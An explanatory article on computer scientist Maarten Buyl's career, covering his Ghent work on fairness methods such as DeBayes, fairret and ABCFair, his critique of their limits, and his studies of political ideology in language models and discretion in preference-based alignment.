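# Maarten Buyl: career and research on AI fairness, alignment and the politics of language models

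## Who is Maarten Buyl, and how has his career developed?

Maarten Buyl is a computer scientist who trained at Ghent University in Belgium and studies how artificial intelligence can treat people unfairly. His first papers offer methods for reducing unequal treatment between groups, for instance when software screens job applicants. From 2024 he also wrote about the political leanings of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and about who decides what counts as good behaviour when developers train them. He did nearly all of this work with others, most often Tijl De Bie, a professor at Ghent.

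### Doctoral research at Ghent

Buyl joined Ghent University's Department of Electronics and Information Systems on 1 September 2019, according to his profile on the Flemish research portal (researchportal.be, *Maarten Buyl*). The profile lists no earlier degrees. The university's Special Research Fund (BOF in Dutch) funded his doctoral project, "A network embedding approach to a fair, efficient and fulfilling job market", from 1 November 2020 to 31 December 2023.

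De Bie leads the Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics (AIDA) group, in which Buyl worked. Some of the papers list AIDA as the affiliation and others list IDLab, the Internet Technology and Data Science Lab. AIDA is part of IDLab, according to the group's page *Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics (AIDA) Research Group*, so a paper from "IDLab, Ghent University" with De Bie's name on it comes from the same group. IDLab is a joint initiative of the universities of Ghent and Antwerp, according to imec's *IDLab*, and belongs to imec, a Belgian research centre for chips and digital technology.

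The grant's title refers to network embedding, which gives each node in a network, here each job seeker and each vacancy, a list of numbers. An algorithm adjusts the numbers until they predict which nodes are linked. The software can then recommend a vacancy to a job seeker whose numbers match it well. But if the existing links come from a biased labour market, for example one where employers mostly hired men for technical posts, the numbers will encode that bias and the recommendations will repeat it. In *The KL-Divergence between a Graph Model and its Fair I-Projection* (2021), Buyl and De Bie argue that networks of relations between people inevitably reflect such prejudice and inequality. They had already addressed this problem before the grant began, in *DeBayes* (2020), which presents a method for removing bias from network embeddings.

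His later fairness papers are mostly about a simpler object, the classifier, which is a model that assigns cases to categories, such as "invite" or "reject" for job applicants. These decisions should not depend unfairly on sensitive attributes, which are personal characteristics such as gender or disability. Measuring unfairness requires defining it, and two definitions recur in this field.

Demographic parity requires every group to receive the favourable decision at the same rate. If Ŷ = 1 means an invitation and A is the applicant's group, then P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) must be the same for every group a. Equal opportunity requires equal rates only among people who qualify for the favourable decision. If Y = 1 means "qualified", then P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) must be the same for every a.

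A classifier can satisfy equal opportunity without satisfying demographic parity, and vice versa. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women qualify. A classifier that invites exactly the qualified applicants satisfies equal opportunity, because every qualified applicant gets an invitation regardless of gender. It fails demographic parity, because it invites 60% of the men and 30% of the women. If the employer instead splits the same 90 interview places evenly, 45 to each group, demographic parity holds. But then at most 45 of the 60 qualified men (75%) can get an invitation, so equal opportunity fails if the employer invites all 30 qualified women.

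Much of Buyl's technical work aims to bring a classifier closer to whichever fairness condition its user has chosen. *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) proposed one method. MaryBeth Defrance, a colleague at Ghent, became the other regular collaborator on these tools. She wrote *fairret* (2024) with Buyl and De Bie, which presents training terms that penalise differences between groups, and was first author of *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for comparing fairness methods. The fairret paper came with software owned by Ghent University's AIDA group, and the documentation gives Buyl's address for potential contributors.

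During his doctorate, Buyl wrote two papers without a Ghent supervisor as co-author. One was *Tackling Algorithmic Disability Discrimination in the Hiring Process* (2022), an ethical, legal and technical analysis written with Christina Cociancig, Cristina Frattone and Nele Roekens. Like his grant, it deals with hiring, but its approach is much less mathematical.

The other, *RankFormer* (2023), which Buyl wrote with Paul Missault and Pierre-Antoine Sondag, is about learning to rank rather than fairness. Learning to rank is the task of putting the most relevant items at the top of a list, as a search engine does. A "listwise" method learns from the items in a list together, so a click on the third result counts as evidence that it was better than its neighbours. This leaves out what the user thought of the list as a whole. A user who clicks on nothing shows no preference between the items,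 but gives a fairly clear sign that the whole list was poor. RankFormer therefore adds "listwide" labels, which apply to the entire list, to listwise training. The topic fits Buyl's portal profile, which lists "Recommender Systems" first among his research interests.

Ghent University announced that Buyl would publicly defend his doctoral thesis on AI fairness on the same day as a symposium he organised with Defrance and De Bie. The symposium brought together technical researchers and people from industry and policy. According to the announcement, the thesis proposes technical tools against algorithmic bias and discusses why such tools alone cannot make a decision process fair. The announcement gives neither the thesis title nor the year, but a talk given that day helps date the defence. Jelle Hoedemaekers of Agoria, the Belgian technology federation, spoke about the EU's AI Act and treated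 the political agreement on it as settled. Negotiators reached that agreement in December 2023, so the defence took place that month at the earliest, and more probably in early 2024, after the BOF grant had run out.

The second theme of the thesis, the limits of the tools, reached a wider audience at about the same time. Buyl and De Bie (2024) published their criticism, *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, in the February issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. They presented it on 3 July 2024 at the Third European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness, whose proceedings also include a paper on the fairret software.

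### Language models and Belgian politics

A large language model (LLM) learns to generate language by training on large amounts of text. Buyl's main collaborators on LLMs were two other Ghent researchers, Alexander Rogiers and Sander Noels.

Rogiers was first author of *KamerRaad* (2024) and Buyl second, followed by Bo Kang and De Bie. KamerRaad is a search tool for Belgian national politics; "Kamer" is the Dutch name for the lower house of the federal parliament. Readers who want to know what politicians have said about a subject may have to search many long parliamentary records. The tool uses language models to summarise this material hierarchically, building broader summaries from more detailed ones, and lets users ask questions about it in conversation. Buyl's best-known study also concerns language models and politics, but it examines the politics of the text that the models generate.

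That study, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), compares how models describe prominent political figures. Buyl, Rogiers and Noels share first authorship. The team was much larger than for any of the fairness papers. Dolan (2026) lists eleven authors, with De Bie last, in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, a news article for the website PsyPost. The study appeared as a preprint on 24 October 2024, and a revision followed on 30 January 2025. The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* had published it by the time of Dolan's article in February 2026.

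Noels then led a companion project, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), which studied moderation and censorship in language models. Buyl was third of seven authors. Guillaume Bied, Jefrey Lijffijt and De Bie worked on both studies. De Bie told Dolan that much of the group's continuing research centres on the value systems underlying language models and on their ability to persuade. Buyl's publications fit that description and include a 2024 survey of persuasion by language models and an August 2025 preprint on trust between models.

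### The alignment paper with Harvard

Alignment means making an AI system act according to human intentions and stated principles. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) examine how much discretion the usual procedure gives the people and programs that judge a model's responses.

The procedure starts with an annotator, a person or model that judges which of two AI responses is better. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, which learns to give each response a score. The standard assumption is that the gap between two scores determines how likely an annotator is to prefer one response to the other. For a request x and two responses y₀ and y₁ with scores r(x, y₀) and r(x, y₁), the probability of preferring y₁ is

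P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' recorded choices as closely as possible. The developers then train the language model itself to produce responses that score highly, with a restraint that keeps it close to an earlier version. Nothing in the formula registers why an annotator preferred one response, and the paper on discretion starts from that omission.

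Flavio du Pin Calmon of Harvard is the paper's last author, and De Bie is not an author. Buyl contributed equally with Hadi Khalaf, Claudio Mayrink Verdun and Lucas Monteiro Paes, all three at Harvard, and the four are listed alphabetically. The remaining author, Caio Vieira Machado, had posts at Oxford, Harvard and the University of São Paulo.

It is less clear whether Buyl worked at Harvard in person. The paper lists Ghent as his only affiliation and gives a Ghent address for correspondence. Its acknowledgements include four project numbers from the Research Foundation – Flanders (FWO), among them V437824N, but don't explain what each one paid for, so they don't establish that he made a research stay or when. The work was also funded by the Flemish government's AI research programme, the US National Science Foundation and the European Research Council, through De Bie's VIGILIA grant from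 the latter. OpenAI provided free use of its GPT-4o model for the experiments.

### Publications and latest affiliation

The bibliography page *Maarten Buyl* on csauthors.net lists at least 19 papers between 2020 and 2025, though this slightly overstates his output because it includes two versions of the optimal transport paper and two papers on fairret. He continued to work on fairness after he took up language models. His 2025 papers include *BiMi Sheets*, on information sheets for methods that reduce bias, and *Biased Heritage*, on datasets for recognising facial expressions.

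The table below lists Buyl's main works. ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR are leading machine learning conferences, KDD and ECML-PKDD also cover data mining, and FAccT is devoted to fairness, accountability and transparency. For most of the conference papers, the author order follows ML Anthology's *Buyl, Maarten* page, because researchportal.be includes the editors of some proceedings in its author lists. For example, it lists eight authors for the optimal transport paper, which has two.

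| Year | Work | Venue | Buyl's place among the authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | *DeBayes* | ICML | First of 2 |
| 2021 | *The KL-Divergence between a Graph Model and its Fair I-Projection* | ECML-PKDD | First of 2 |
| 2022 | *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* | NeurIPS | First of 2 |
| 2022 | *Tackling Algorithmic Disability Discrimination in the Hiring Process* | FAccT | First of 4 |
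| 2023 | *RankFormer* | KDD | First of 3 |
| 2024 | *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* | *Communications of the ACM* | First of 2 |
| 2024 | *fairret* | ICLR | First of 3 |
| 2024 | *ABCFair* | NeurIPS | Second of 3 |
| 2024 | *KamerRaad* | ECML-PKDD | Second of 4 |
| 2024 | *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* | Preprint, later *npj Artificial Intelligence* | Joint first of 11 |
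| 2025 | *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* | FAccT | Joint first of 6 |
| 2025 | *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* | ECML-PKDD | Third of 7 |

In computer science the first author has usually done most of the work, though alphabetical order could also put a surname beginning with B first. De Bie co-wrote nine of the twelve works, all except the disability paper, RankFormer and the alignment paper.

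Buyl's most recent dated affiliation is Ghent University, given on the alignment paper of February 2025. His undated profile on researchportal.be still describes him as a member of the department, and Dolan's article of February 2026 names him as an author but does not state his position.

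## How do his methods make machine learning fairer?

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a classifier selects 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates differ by 20 percentage points, so demographic parity fails. If 75 of the men and 50 of the women are qualified, and the classifier selects 54 of those men and 36 of those women, it selects 72% of the qualified people in each group, so equal opportunity holds.

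Whether this classifier needs correcting depends on which definition of fairness its user adopts. Most of Buyl's methods turn that definition into a fairness regulariser, a number that is zero when the classifier is fair and grows with the disparity between groups. The classifier is then trained to keep both this number and its prediction errors low. His first method, DeBayes, works differently.

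### Removing bias from networks

*DeBayes* (Buyl and De Bie, 2020) builds on Conditional Network Embedding (CNE), an existing technique that predicts links using an embedding and a "prior". The embedding is a list of numbers for each node. The prior is a set of link probabilities that the software calculates beforehand from simple facts, such as how many links each node has. Training then fits the embedding to whatever the prior leaves unexplained.

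DeBayes is designed to use the prior to keep information such as political leaning out of the embedding. In a network of American political blogs, for example, liberal blogs link mostly to liberal blogs. With an ordinary prior, the embedding captures this pattern by placing liberal and conservative blogs in separate clusters. DeBayes instead trains with a prior that already includes how many links each blog has to each side, so encoding political leaning in the embedding would add little information. To predict links, the user then switches to a prior without those counts.

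Buyl and De Bie tested the result by training other classifiers to recover sensitive attributes from the embeddings. On a network of film ratings, these classifiers predicted users' gender, age and occupation about as well as guessing would. On a network of 3,980 computer scientists linked by co-authorship, one classifier could still predict which continent an author worked on.

Clean embeddings don't guarantee fair predictions, though. In their 2021 paper on graph models, Buyl and De Bie tried DeBayes on three networks and compared it with a new method of their own. The new method accepts any model h that assigns a probability to each possible link. Among all the models that satisfy the chosen fairness condition, an algorithm finds the one closest to h, called h_fair. Training then minimises

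prediction loss + γ × D(h_fair ‖ h),

where γ sets the weight of the penalty. D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much information is lost when one probability distribution stands in for another. The algorithm finds h_fair again each time training changes h.

For networks, demographic parity means that the model predicts the same share of connected pairs within groups as between them. Equal opportunity applies the same idea only to links that really exist. The table gives the results for the political blogs. AUC measures predictive quality. It is the chance that the model scores a real link above a non-existent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The gaps are the largest differences between pairs of groups.

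| Method | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNE, no fairness method | 0.962 | 0.077 | 0.226 |
| DeBayes | 0.937 | 0.012 | 0.065 |
| CNE with demographic parity penalty | 0.882 | 0.010 | 0.151 |
| CNE with equal opportunity penalty | 0.959 | 0.064 | 0.043 |

The equal opportunity penalty beats DeBayes on both equal opportunity and AUC. For demographic parity, DeBayes is about as fair as the penalty and predicts much better, so the paper's claim that the penalty outperforms DeBayes is too strong here. The paper also says that DeBayes failed to improve on CNE's fairness, which is wrong for the blogs but about right for the other two networks. The demographic parity gap for age rose from 0.046 to 0.062 on the film ratings, and the gap for gender stayed at 0.001 on a Facebook friendship network.

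The main advantage of the 2021 method is that it worked with four different graph models and lets the user choose the fairness condition. However, it raised the training time of one simple model on the blogs from 60 to 349 seconds, and it widened the gap in a few cases where the gap was already small. More recent work builds fairness into the structure of the model. *FairProp* (2026) adds fairness-promoting layers to a neural network for graphs, and reports a demographic parity gap near zero for link prediction and the best trade-off among the methods it tested.

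### Moving scores between similar people

In their 2022 paper, Buyl and De Bie kept the idea of measuring the distance to the nearest fair model, but applied it to classifiers and measured the distance with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible. Here the quantity is the classifier's scores.

Suppose that in the hiring example the men's scores add up to 60 and the women's to 40. Demographic parity requires 50 for each group, so ten points have to move from men to women. There are many ways to do this, and the cheapest moves points between men and women who resemble each other in everything but gender. If P_ij is the amount of score that moves from person i to person j, and C_ij is the distance between their non-sensitive features, the unfairness of the classifier is

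the smallest possible value of Σ C_ij P_ij,

on two conditions. The amounts that each person keeps and gives away must add up to their original score, and the scores that everyone ends up with must be fair. The exact minimum is awkward to use in training because it doesn't respond smoothly to small changes in the scores. Buyl and De Bie therefore smoothed it, and subtracted a correction so that a fair classifier still costs nothing.

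On four datasets, they compared this regulariser with a simpler one that uses only the scores and ignores how similar people are. The two did about equally well for demographic parity, so the extra computation brought no clear benefit. The transport method did better on equalised odds, which requires equal selection rates among qualified people and also among unqualified people. The hiring example fails this test because the classifier selects 6 of the 25 unqualified men (24%) and 4 of the 50 unqualified women (8%). The advantage was clear on US census data and on hospital records of diabetes patients, but no method stood out on Dutch census data. To explain the advantage, Buyl and De Bie suggest that people with the same outcome tend to have similar features, which makes exchanges between them easier.

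### fairret

Each of these methods had its own mathematics and code. *fairret* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023), presented at ICLR in 2024, combines many regularisers in one framework. The researchers released it as a library for PyTorch, a widely used tool for training neural networks. PyTorch automatically calculates how each adjustable number in a model affects the training objective, so a developer can add a new term to that objective with a few lines of code. Older toolkits such as Fairlearn and AIF360 are mostly designed to control the whole training process and retrain the model as needed.

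The framework starts from the observation that many fairness definitions compare a fraction between groups. For group k and classifier f, the general form of the fraction is

γ(k; f) = E[S_k(α₀ + f(X)β₀)] / E[S_k(α₁ + f(X)β₁)].

E is the average over everyone in the data. S_k is 1 for members of group k and 0 for everyone else, and f(X) is 1 for people the classifier selects. The four terms α₀, β₀, α₁ and β₁ determine which definition the fraction expresses. They may depend on a person's features X and true outcome Y, but not on the group or the classifier. A classifier is fair if γ(k; f) for every group k equals γ̄(f), the value computed over everyone.

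For demographic parity, β₀ and α₁ are 1 and the other two terms are 0, so the fraction for men is the 60 selected men over all 100 men. For equal opportunity, β₀ and α₁ are Y instead, which restricts both counts to qualified people. The fraction is then the 54 qualified men who were selected over all 75 qualified men.

The library's basic measure of unfairness is the relative distance between a group's fraction and the overall one:

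v_k = |γ(k; f) / γ̄(f) − 1|.

In the hiring example the overall selection rate is 50%, so v is |0.60/0.50 − 1| = 0.2 for men and |0.40/0.50 − 1| = 0.2 for women. The "Norm" regulariser combines these values into one number, for instance by adding them to get 0.4. If training shifts the selections to 55 men and 45 women, the total falls to 0.2, and it reaches zero when 50 of each are selected. If the chosen definition is equal opportunity, the total is zero from the start, so the regulariser has no effect on the classifier. The table applies six of the definitions that fairret supports to the same 200 decisions.

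| Definition | Fraction compared | Men | Women | Everyone | Largest v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | Selected / all | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Equal opportunity | Selected and qualified / qualified | 72% | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Predictive parity | Selected and qualified / selected | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| False positive parity | Selected but unqualified / unqualified | 24% | 8% | 13.3% | 0.80 |
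| Accuracy equality | Correct decisions / all | 73% | 82% | 77.5% | 0.06 |
| Treatment equality | Qualified but rejected / selected but unqualified | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The full training objective is the prediction loss plus λ times the regulariser, where the user sets λ. In practice the library works with scores between 0 and 1 rather than yes-or-no decisions, because only scores can change gradually during training. As a result, groups with equal average scores can still receive unequal decisions. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.6, while half of another group scores 0.9 and half 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, so the regulariser for demographic parity is zero. But an employer who selects everyone above 0.5 will take all of the first group and half of the second.

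Regularisers like Norm push all the scores in a group up or down together. fairret also includes projection regularisers, which generalise the 2021 method and can adjust each person's score differently. They find the fair set of scores closest to the current ones, while keeping the overall fraction the same, and penalise the distance. If the classifier scored every man 0.6 and every woman 0.4, the nearest fair scores would be 0.5 for everyone, and the KL version of the penalty would be about 0.02.

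Buyl and colleagues tested the library on bank marketing, credit card defaults, law school admissions and incomes in the US census. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, the fairrets reduced unfairness with little loss of AUC and did better than three existing regularisers. The KL projection gave the best results. The older regularisers could handle only one sensitive attribute and one notion of fairness, which explains part of the fairrets' lead, but the fairrets stayed ahead when the researchers measured unfairness for a single attribute.

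Predictive parity and treatment equality were much harder to enforce. In these definitions the classifier's decisions also appear in the denominator, which complicates the optimisation. In most cases the KL projection made both fairness and AUC worse. SmoothMax, a violation-based regulariser that approximates the largest v_k, never made fairness worse, but its gains were smaller on new data than on the training data. Users can select any of these definitions in fairret, but it reliably enforces only some of them.

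The library can handle several sensitive attributes at once, but it checks them separately. For example, suppose there are four people, one for each combination of two traits, and those with both traits or neither score 0.7 while those with exactly one score 0.3. Every group defined by a single trait averages 0.5, so the regulariser adds no penalty despite the gap between combinations. A user can avoid this by treating each combination as its own group, if the groups are large enough to measure.

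A fairret is a penalty for unfairness, so a trained model may still be somewhat unfair if that improves its predictions. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) instead uses a network layer that guarantees the chosen fairness condition, and reports consistent improvements over common methods.

### Comparing methods under the same conditions

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) argue in *ABCFair* that earlier benchmarks were a poor guide for developers choosing between fairness methods, because they ranked methods that were solving different problems.

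The choice of definition is one source of confusion. A method designed for equal opportunity would change nothing in the hiring example, so it would look useless to someone measuring demographic parity. Benchmarks also differed in how they grouped people, and lumping everyone into "advantaged" and "disadvantaged" can hide severe bias against a smaller group. Some methods produce scores for a human to consider and others produce final decisions, and a method can be fair on one and unfair on the other. Finally, some methods alter the training data, some (like fairret) alter the training process, and some adjust the finished decisions. Adjusting decisions usually requires knowing each applicant's group at the time, which is often impossible in practice.

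The ABCFair software lets researchers set these conditions and run every method under them. Defrance and colleagues used it on ten methods, including two fairrets. On census data about public health insurance, covering more than 1.1 million people, a classifier without any fairness method had an AUC of 81.2%. When they measured demographic parity on scores, fairret's KL projection kept the AUC at 81.2% at every limit on unfairness they tried. With Error Parity, a method that gives each group its own cut-off, the AUC fell to between 68% and 70%.

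The ranking reversed on yes-or-no decisions. With several sensitive attributes checked separately, the ordinary classifier had an accuracy of 78.8% and a largest violation v of 0.50. Error Parity reduced the violation to 0.10 with an accuracy of 77.5%. Neither fairret reduced it even to 0.30 at any strength tested. The gap between scores and decisions described above is therefore a serious limitation for anyone who uses fairret to train a system that makes decisions automatically.

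Defrance and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by André Cruz and Moritz Hardt that methods acting before or during training cannot achieve a better trade-off than group-specific cut-offs applied to the best available classifiers. fairret's remaining advantage is a practical one, since it needs the sensitive attributes during training but not when the classifier scores a new applicant.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

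Demographic parity, unlike equal opportunity, can make even a perfect classifier less accurate. In the hiring example, 75 men and 50 women are qualified, so any classifier that selects equal numbers of men and women must get at least 25 of the 200 decisions wrong, by rejecting qualified men, selecting unqualified women or both.

This reasoning assumes that the label "qualified" is correct. If it came from prejudiced managers, some of the 25 "errors" would be corrections. ABCFair includes a rare dataset that can be used to check this. For each of 856 school pupils, it records both a human guess at how well the pupil would do and the actual result. Defrance and colleagues trained classifiers on the guesses. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when tested against other guesses, as in most earlier studies, but more accurate when tested against the actual results. Methods that seemed to trade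 off fairness and accuracy better when tested on the guesses did worse on the actual results. The dataset is small and the school results are probably somewhat biased too, so the finding doesn't show that classifiers can generally be made fairer without losing accuracy, but it does show that a benchmark with biased labels can favour the wrong method.

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the accuracy loss is unavoidable when the labels are sound, using only each person's group and probability of qualifying. Without a fairness condition, the most accurate rule selects everyone whose probability is at least 1/2. Under demographic parity, the best rule raises this cut-off for one group and lowers it for the other, in each case by λ/(2π), where π is that group's share of the population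 and λ is a separate parameter that plays a similar role to the regulariser's weight. With two groups of equal size and λ = 0.1, the cut-offs become 0.6 and 0.4. Varying λ gives the lowest possible error at each level of unfairness.

Sharma and colleagues compared this estimate with several methods, including fairret, and fairret did not beat it, as expected if the estimate of the optimum is correct. The estimate lets developers measure how far a method is from the best possible result, which ABCFair's rankings do not. However, the optimum assumes a classifier that is given each person's group. The networks in the original fairret experiments were not given this information, so they could fall short of the optimum even with a perfect regulariser.

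### Documenting what a method assumes

ABCFair covers ten methods, but researchers have proposed hundreds, and for most of these a developer has to rely on the documentation. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied, Buyl and colleagues (2025) checked the documentation of five toolkits for eight basic facts, such as which models a method works with and whether it guarantees fairness. Only one of the eight was plain from the documentation of their own library, fairret. Six took advanced knowledge of the field to work out, and they couldn't find which types of data the library accepts.

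Defrance and colleagues propose a standard information sheet for bias mitigation methods. It has six sections: metadata, the method itself, its place in the development process, the type of fairness, technical constraints and the datasets used in testing. Fixed labels make the sheets searchable, and free text covers the details. For fairret, the useful entries would be that it acts during training, requires PyTorch, and has an adjustable strength but doesn't guarantee fairness. The sheets are meant to help developers avoid the "portability trap" of reusing a solution in a setting where its assumptions fail. The project's website opened with 24 sheets, and Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that the format needs wide adoption to be of much use.

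Researchers have been slow to change how they test fairness methods. Defrance and colleagues complain that new methods are still compared with a small set of old ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019. The *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) proposes a direct competitor to fairret, but its four fairness baselines are older methods and don't include fairret. *BiMi Sheets* cites evidence that three popular datasets, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, are unsuitable for benchmarking, yet according to the review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), most of the methods it covers were tested on those three. The fairret experiments avoided them, although Buyl and De Bie had used Adult in 2022.

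## What does he think fairness methods and alignment leave undecided?

Before a tool like fairret can make a classifier fairer, someone has to choose a definition of fairness, decide which groups to compare and find out who belongs to them. Buyl and De Bie argue that better algorithms won't settle these questions. Buyl and the Harvard group later made a similar argument about alignment, that a list of principles leaves many decisions to whoever applies it and that it is hard to tell from the finished model how they decided.

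### Eight limits of fairness methods

In *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, first released as a preprint in 2022, Buyl and De Bie identify eight limitations of the field's standard technical methods, including the methods described in the previous section. They call all eight inherent, meaning that AI research can't remove them on its own, but most can still be reduced.

| Limitation | Why it matters | What can reduce it |
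| --- | --- | --- |
| No ground truth | Labels may record past bias, which distorts any measurement based on them | Caution in reading such measurements |
| Crude groups | Averages can hide unfair treatment of a subgroup | Smaller groups, until they become too small to measure |
| Need for sensitive data | Measuring bias takes personal data that people may not want to share | Legal exceptions, at some cost to privacy |
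| No universal definition | Reasonable definitions conflict | Flexible tools, and discussion with the people affected |
| Blind spots | Developers can correct only the biases they know about | Checklists, and monitoring after release |
| Poor portability | A solution for one setting may fail in another | A fresh analysis of each setting |
| Limited power | A human often takes the final decision | Measuring the whole decision process |
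| Openness to abuse | An organisation can pick the definition that suits it | Consequences for breaking ethical commitments |

COMPAS, a tool for estimating whether defendants will reoffend, is an example of several of these limits. Its false positive rate, the share of defendants with no new offence on record whom it had marked as likely reoffenders, was 44.9% for black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, according to slides by Buyl and De Bie. But these figures are based on records of who was caught, not who committed a crime, so they become unreliable if the police watch one group more closely. COMPAS's defenders replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Equal error rates and equal reoffending rates at each score are both reasonable definitions of fairness, but later studies proved that a tool can't generally satisfy both.

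Such a conflict arises in the earlier hiring example, where 75 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women are qualified. Under equalised odds, the employer selects the same share t of qualified people and the same share u of unqualified people from both groups, for a total of 75t + 25u men and 50t + 50u women. Demographic parity requires these totals to be equal, which happens only if t = u. Qualifications then have no effect on an applicant's chance of selection.

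A different problem is how to group people. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, yet several departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Suppose one department admits 60% of applicants and another 20%, regardless of gender. If 80 men and 20 women apply to the first, and 20 men and 80 women to the second, the university admits 52% of the men and 28% of the women. Whether this is unfair depends on whether one compares admission rates within each department or across the whole university, and one can't determine from the statistics which comparison to use.

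Even a fair score can lead to an unfair decision. Buyl and De Bie cite an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, who showed participants an algorithm's risk scores and asked them to assess defendants. On average, participants rated black defendants as riskier than the algorithm did and white defendants as less risky.

Some of these limits are harder to overcome than others. The conflict between definitions is mathematically proven, so better data won't remove it. Whether ground truth is missing depends on the task, and the school dataset in ABCFair shows that researchers can sometimes obtain real outcomes. Access to sensitive data depends partly on law and trust. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, for instance, would allow developers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias.

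Buyl and De Bie also concede that many of the limits apply to fairness in general, so handing the decision back to a human doesn't avoid them. They still see a use for technical methods as part of a broader solution, because data on many decisions can reveal patterns of bias, and because people have to think about what they mean by "fair" to define it formally. In their slides, they add that an adjustment can do more harm than the bias it was meant to correct. They give no general test for when this will happen.

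### Disability in hiring

Disability is hard to handle with methods that compare group averages. In *Tackling Algorithmic Disability Discrimination in the Hiring Process*, Buyl, Cociancig and colleagues (2022) argue that it needs a fundamentally different approach from other protected characteristics. Disability can affect candidates in different ways. One may need more time to complete a test, another may avoid eye contact in an interview, and a third may have a gap in their résumé after a long illness.

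Suppose disabled applicants score five points lower on average, and a fairness method equalizes the averages by adding five points to each of their scores. A candidate who lost 20 points by running out of time is still 15 points short, while one whose disability did not affect their score gains five points without having lost any.

Under the EU's Employment Equality Directive, candidates have a right to reasonable accommodation throughout the hiring process, and an employer who violates that right is discriminating. So the candidate who needed more time may have a legal claim even if the group averages match. To accommodate someone, an employer has to ask which limitations a disability causes, how much they matter for the job and what would help. An employer can't answer these questions using a model of disability that is too vague, and a model that is too rigid will miss individual differences.

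The candidate also has to disclose the disability, which takes trust. Buyl and colleagues cite a finding that people with disabilities are about 41% less likely to get a positive response to a job application, so candidates have good reason to keep quiet. Handing the case to a human recruiter is costly and doesn't guarantee a better result. The proposed AI Act offered job seekers few remedies and demanded training data "free of error", which Buyl and colleagues consider impossible. Of the 82 AI ethics guidelines they examined, only 27% mentioned people with disabilities, and none recognised the opportunity to involve them in developing the principles.

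They think AI would be better used to recommend accommodations to a human recruiter and to help auditors check hiring systems for patterns of bias. Both uses give people information to act on, whereas the methods in the previous section change the scores directly.

### Measuring discretion in alignment

Principles for chatbots are usually much vaguer than fairness definitions. Suppose a user complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating. The chatbot could tell them to see a doctor or reassure them that they probably just need sleep. An annotator who cares most about referring people to experts will choose the first response and one who cares most about reducing anxiety will choose the second, but the dataset records only their choices, not their reasons.

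Buyl and colleagues call this latitude alignment discretion. To measure it, they first compare the two responses under each principle separately. For principle c, the value Pref_c is 1 if response y₁ follows the principle better, −1 if y₀ does, and 0 if neither does. Each pair of responses then falls into one of three categories:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
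- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different responses.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

When the principles reach a consensus, an annotator has no discretion, at least if the principles are sound. The paper therefore defines *arbitrariness* as the share of consensus pairs in which an annotator chooses the response that the principles oppose. Pairs in which the annotator expresses no preference don't count. An annotator who goes against the consensus in 30 of 200 pairs has an arbitrariness of 15%.

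Conflicts between principles show which ones an annotator puts first. The *supremacy* of one principle over another is the share of conflicts between them in which the annotator sides with the first. If two principles conflict in 50 pairs and the annotator sides with the first in 35, the first has a supremacy of 35/50 = 0.7 over the second, and the second has 0.3 over the first. A principle with a supremacy of 1 over every other is "absolute".

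The researchers turn these figures into a ranking by giving each principle a weight w, much like a player's chess rating. They choose the weights so that σ(w₁ − w₂) is as close as possible to the supremacy of principle 1 over principle 2, where σ is the same function that converts reward scores into probabilities. A supremacy of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of about 0.85 between the two weights. With many principles, no set of weights fits every pair exactly, so pairs that often conflict count for more.

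*Discrepancy* is roughly the share of pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite orders, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for reversed ones. If one annotator ranks three principles A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C, they disagree on one of the three pairs, so the discrepancy is 0.33.

### What the experiments found

The researchers applied these measures to two datasets of human choices between responses: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("HH"), with 2,354 test pairs, and PKU-SafeRLHF ("PKU"), with 16,422. Neither dataset came with a full list of the principles behind it, so the researchers used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, an Anthropic project that gathered proposals from the public. These principles range from "be helpful" and "reject cruelty" to "support democracy".

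GPT-4o judged, one principle at a time, which response in each pair followed the principle better, and could answer that neither did. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and discarded the few cases where the order changed the answer. They then compared the human annotators with reward models trained on the human choices, language models trained using those reward models, and three well-known models from 2024.

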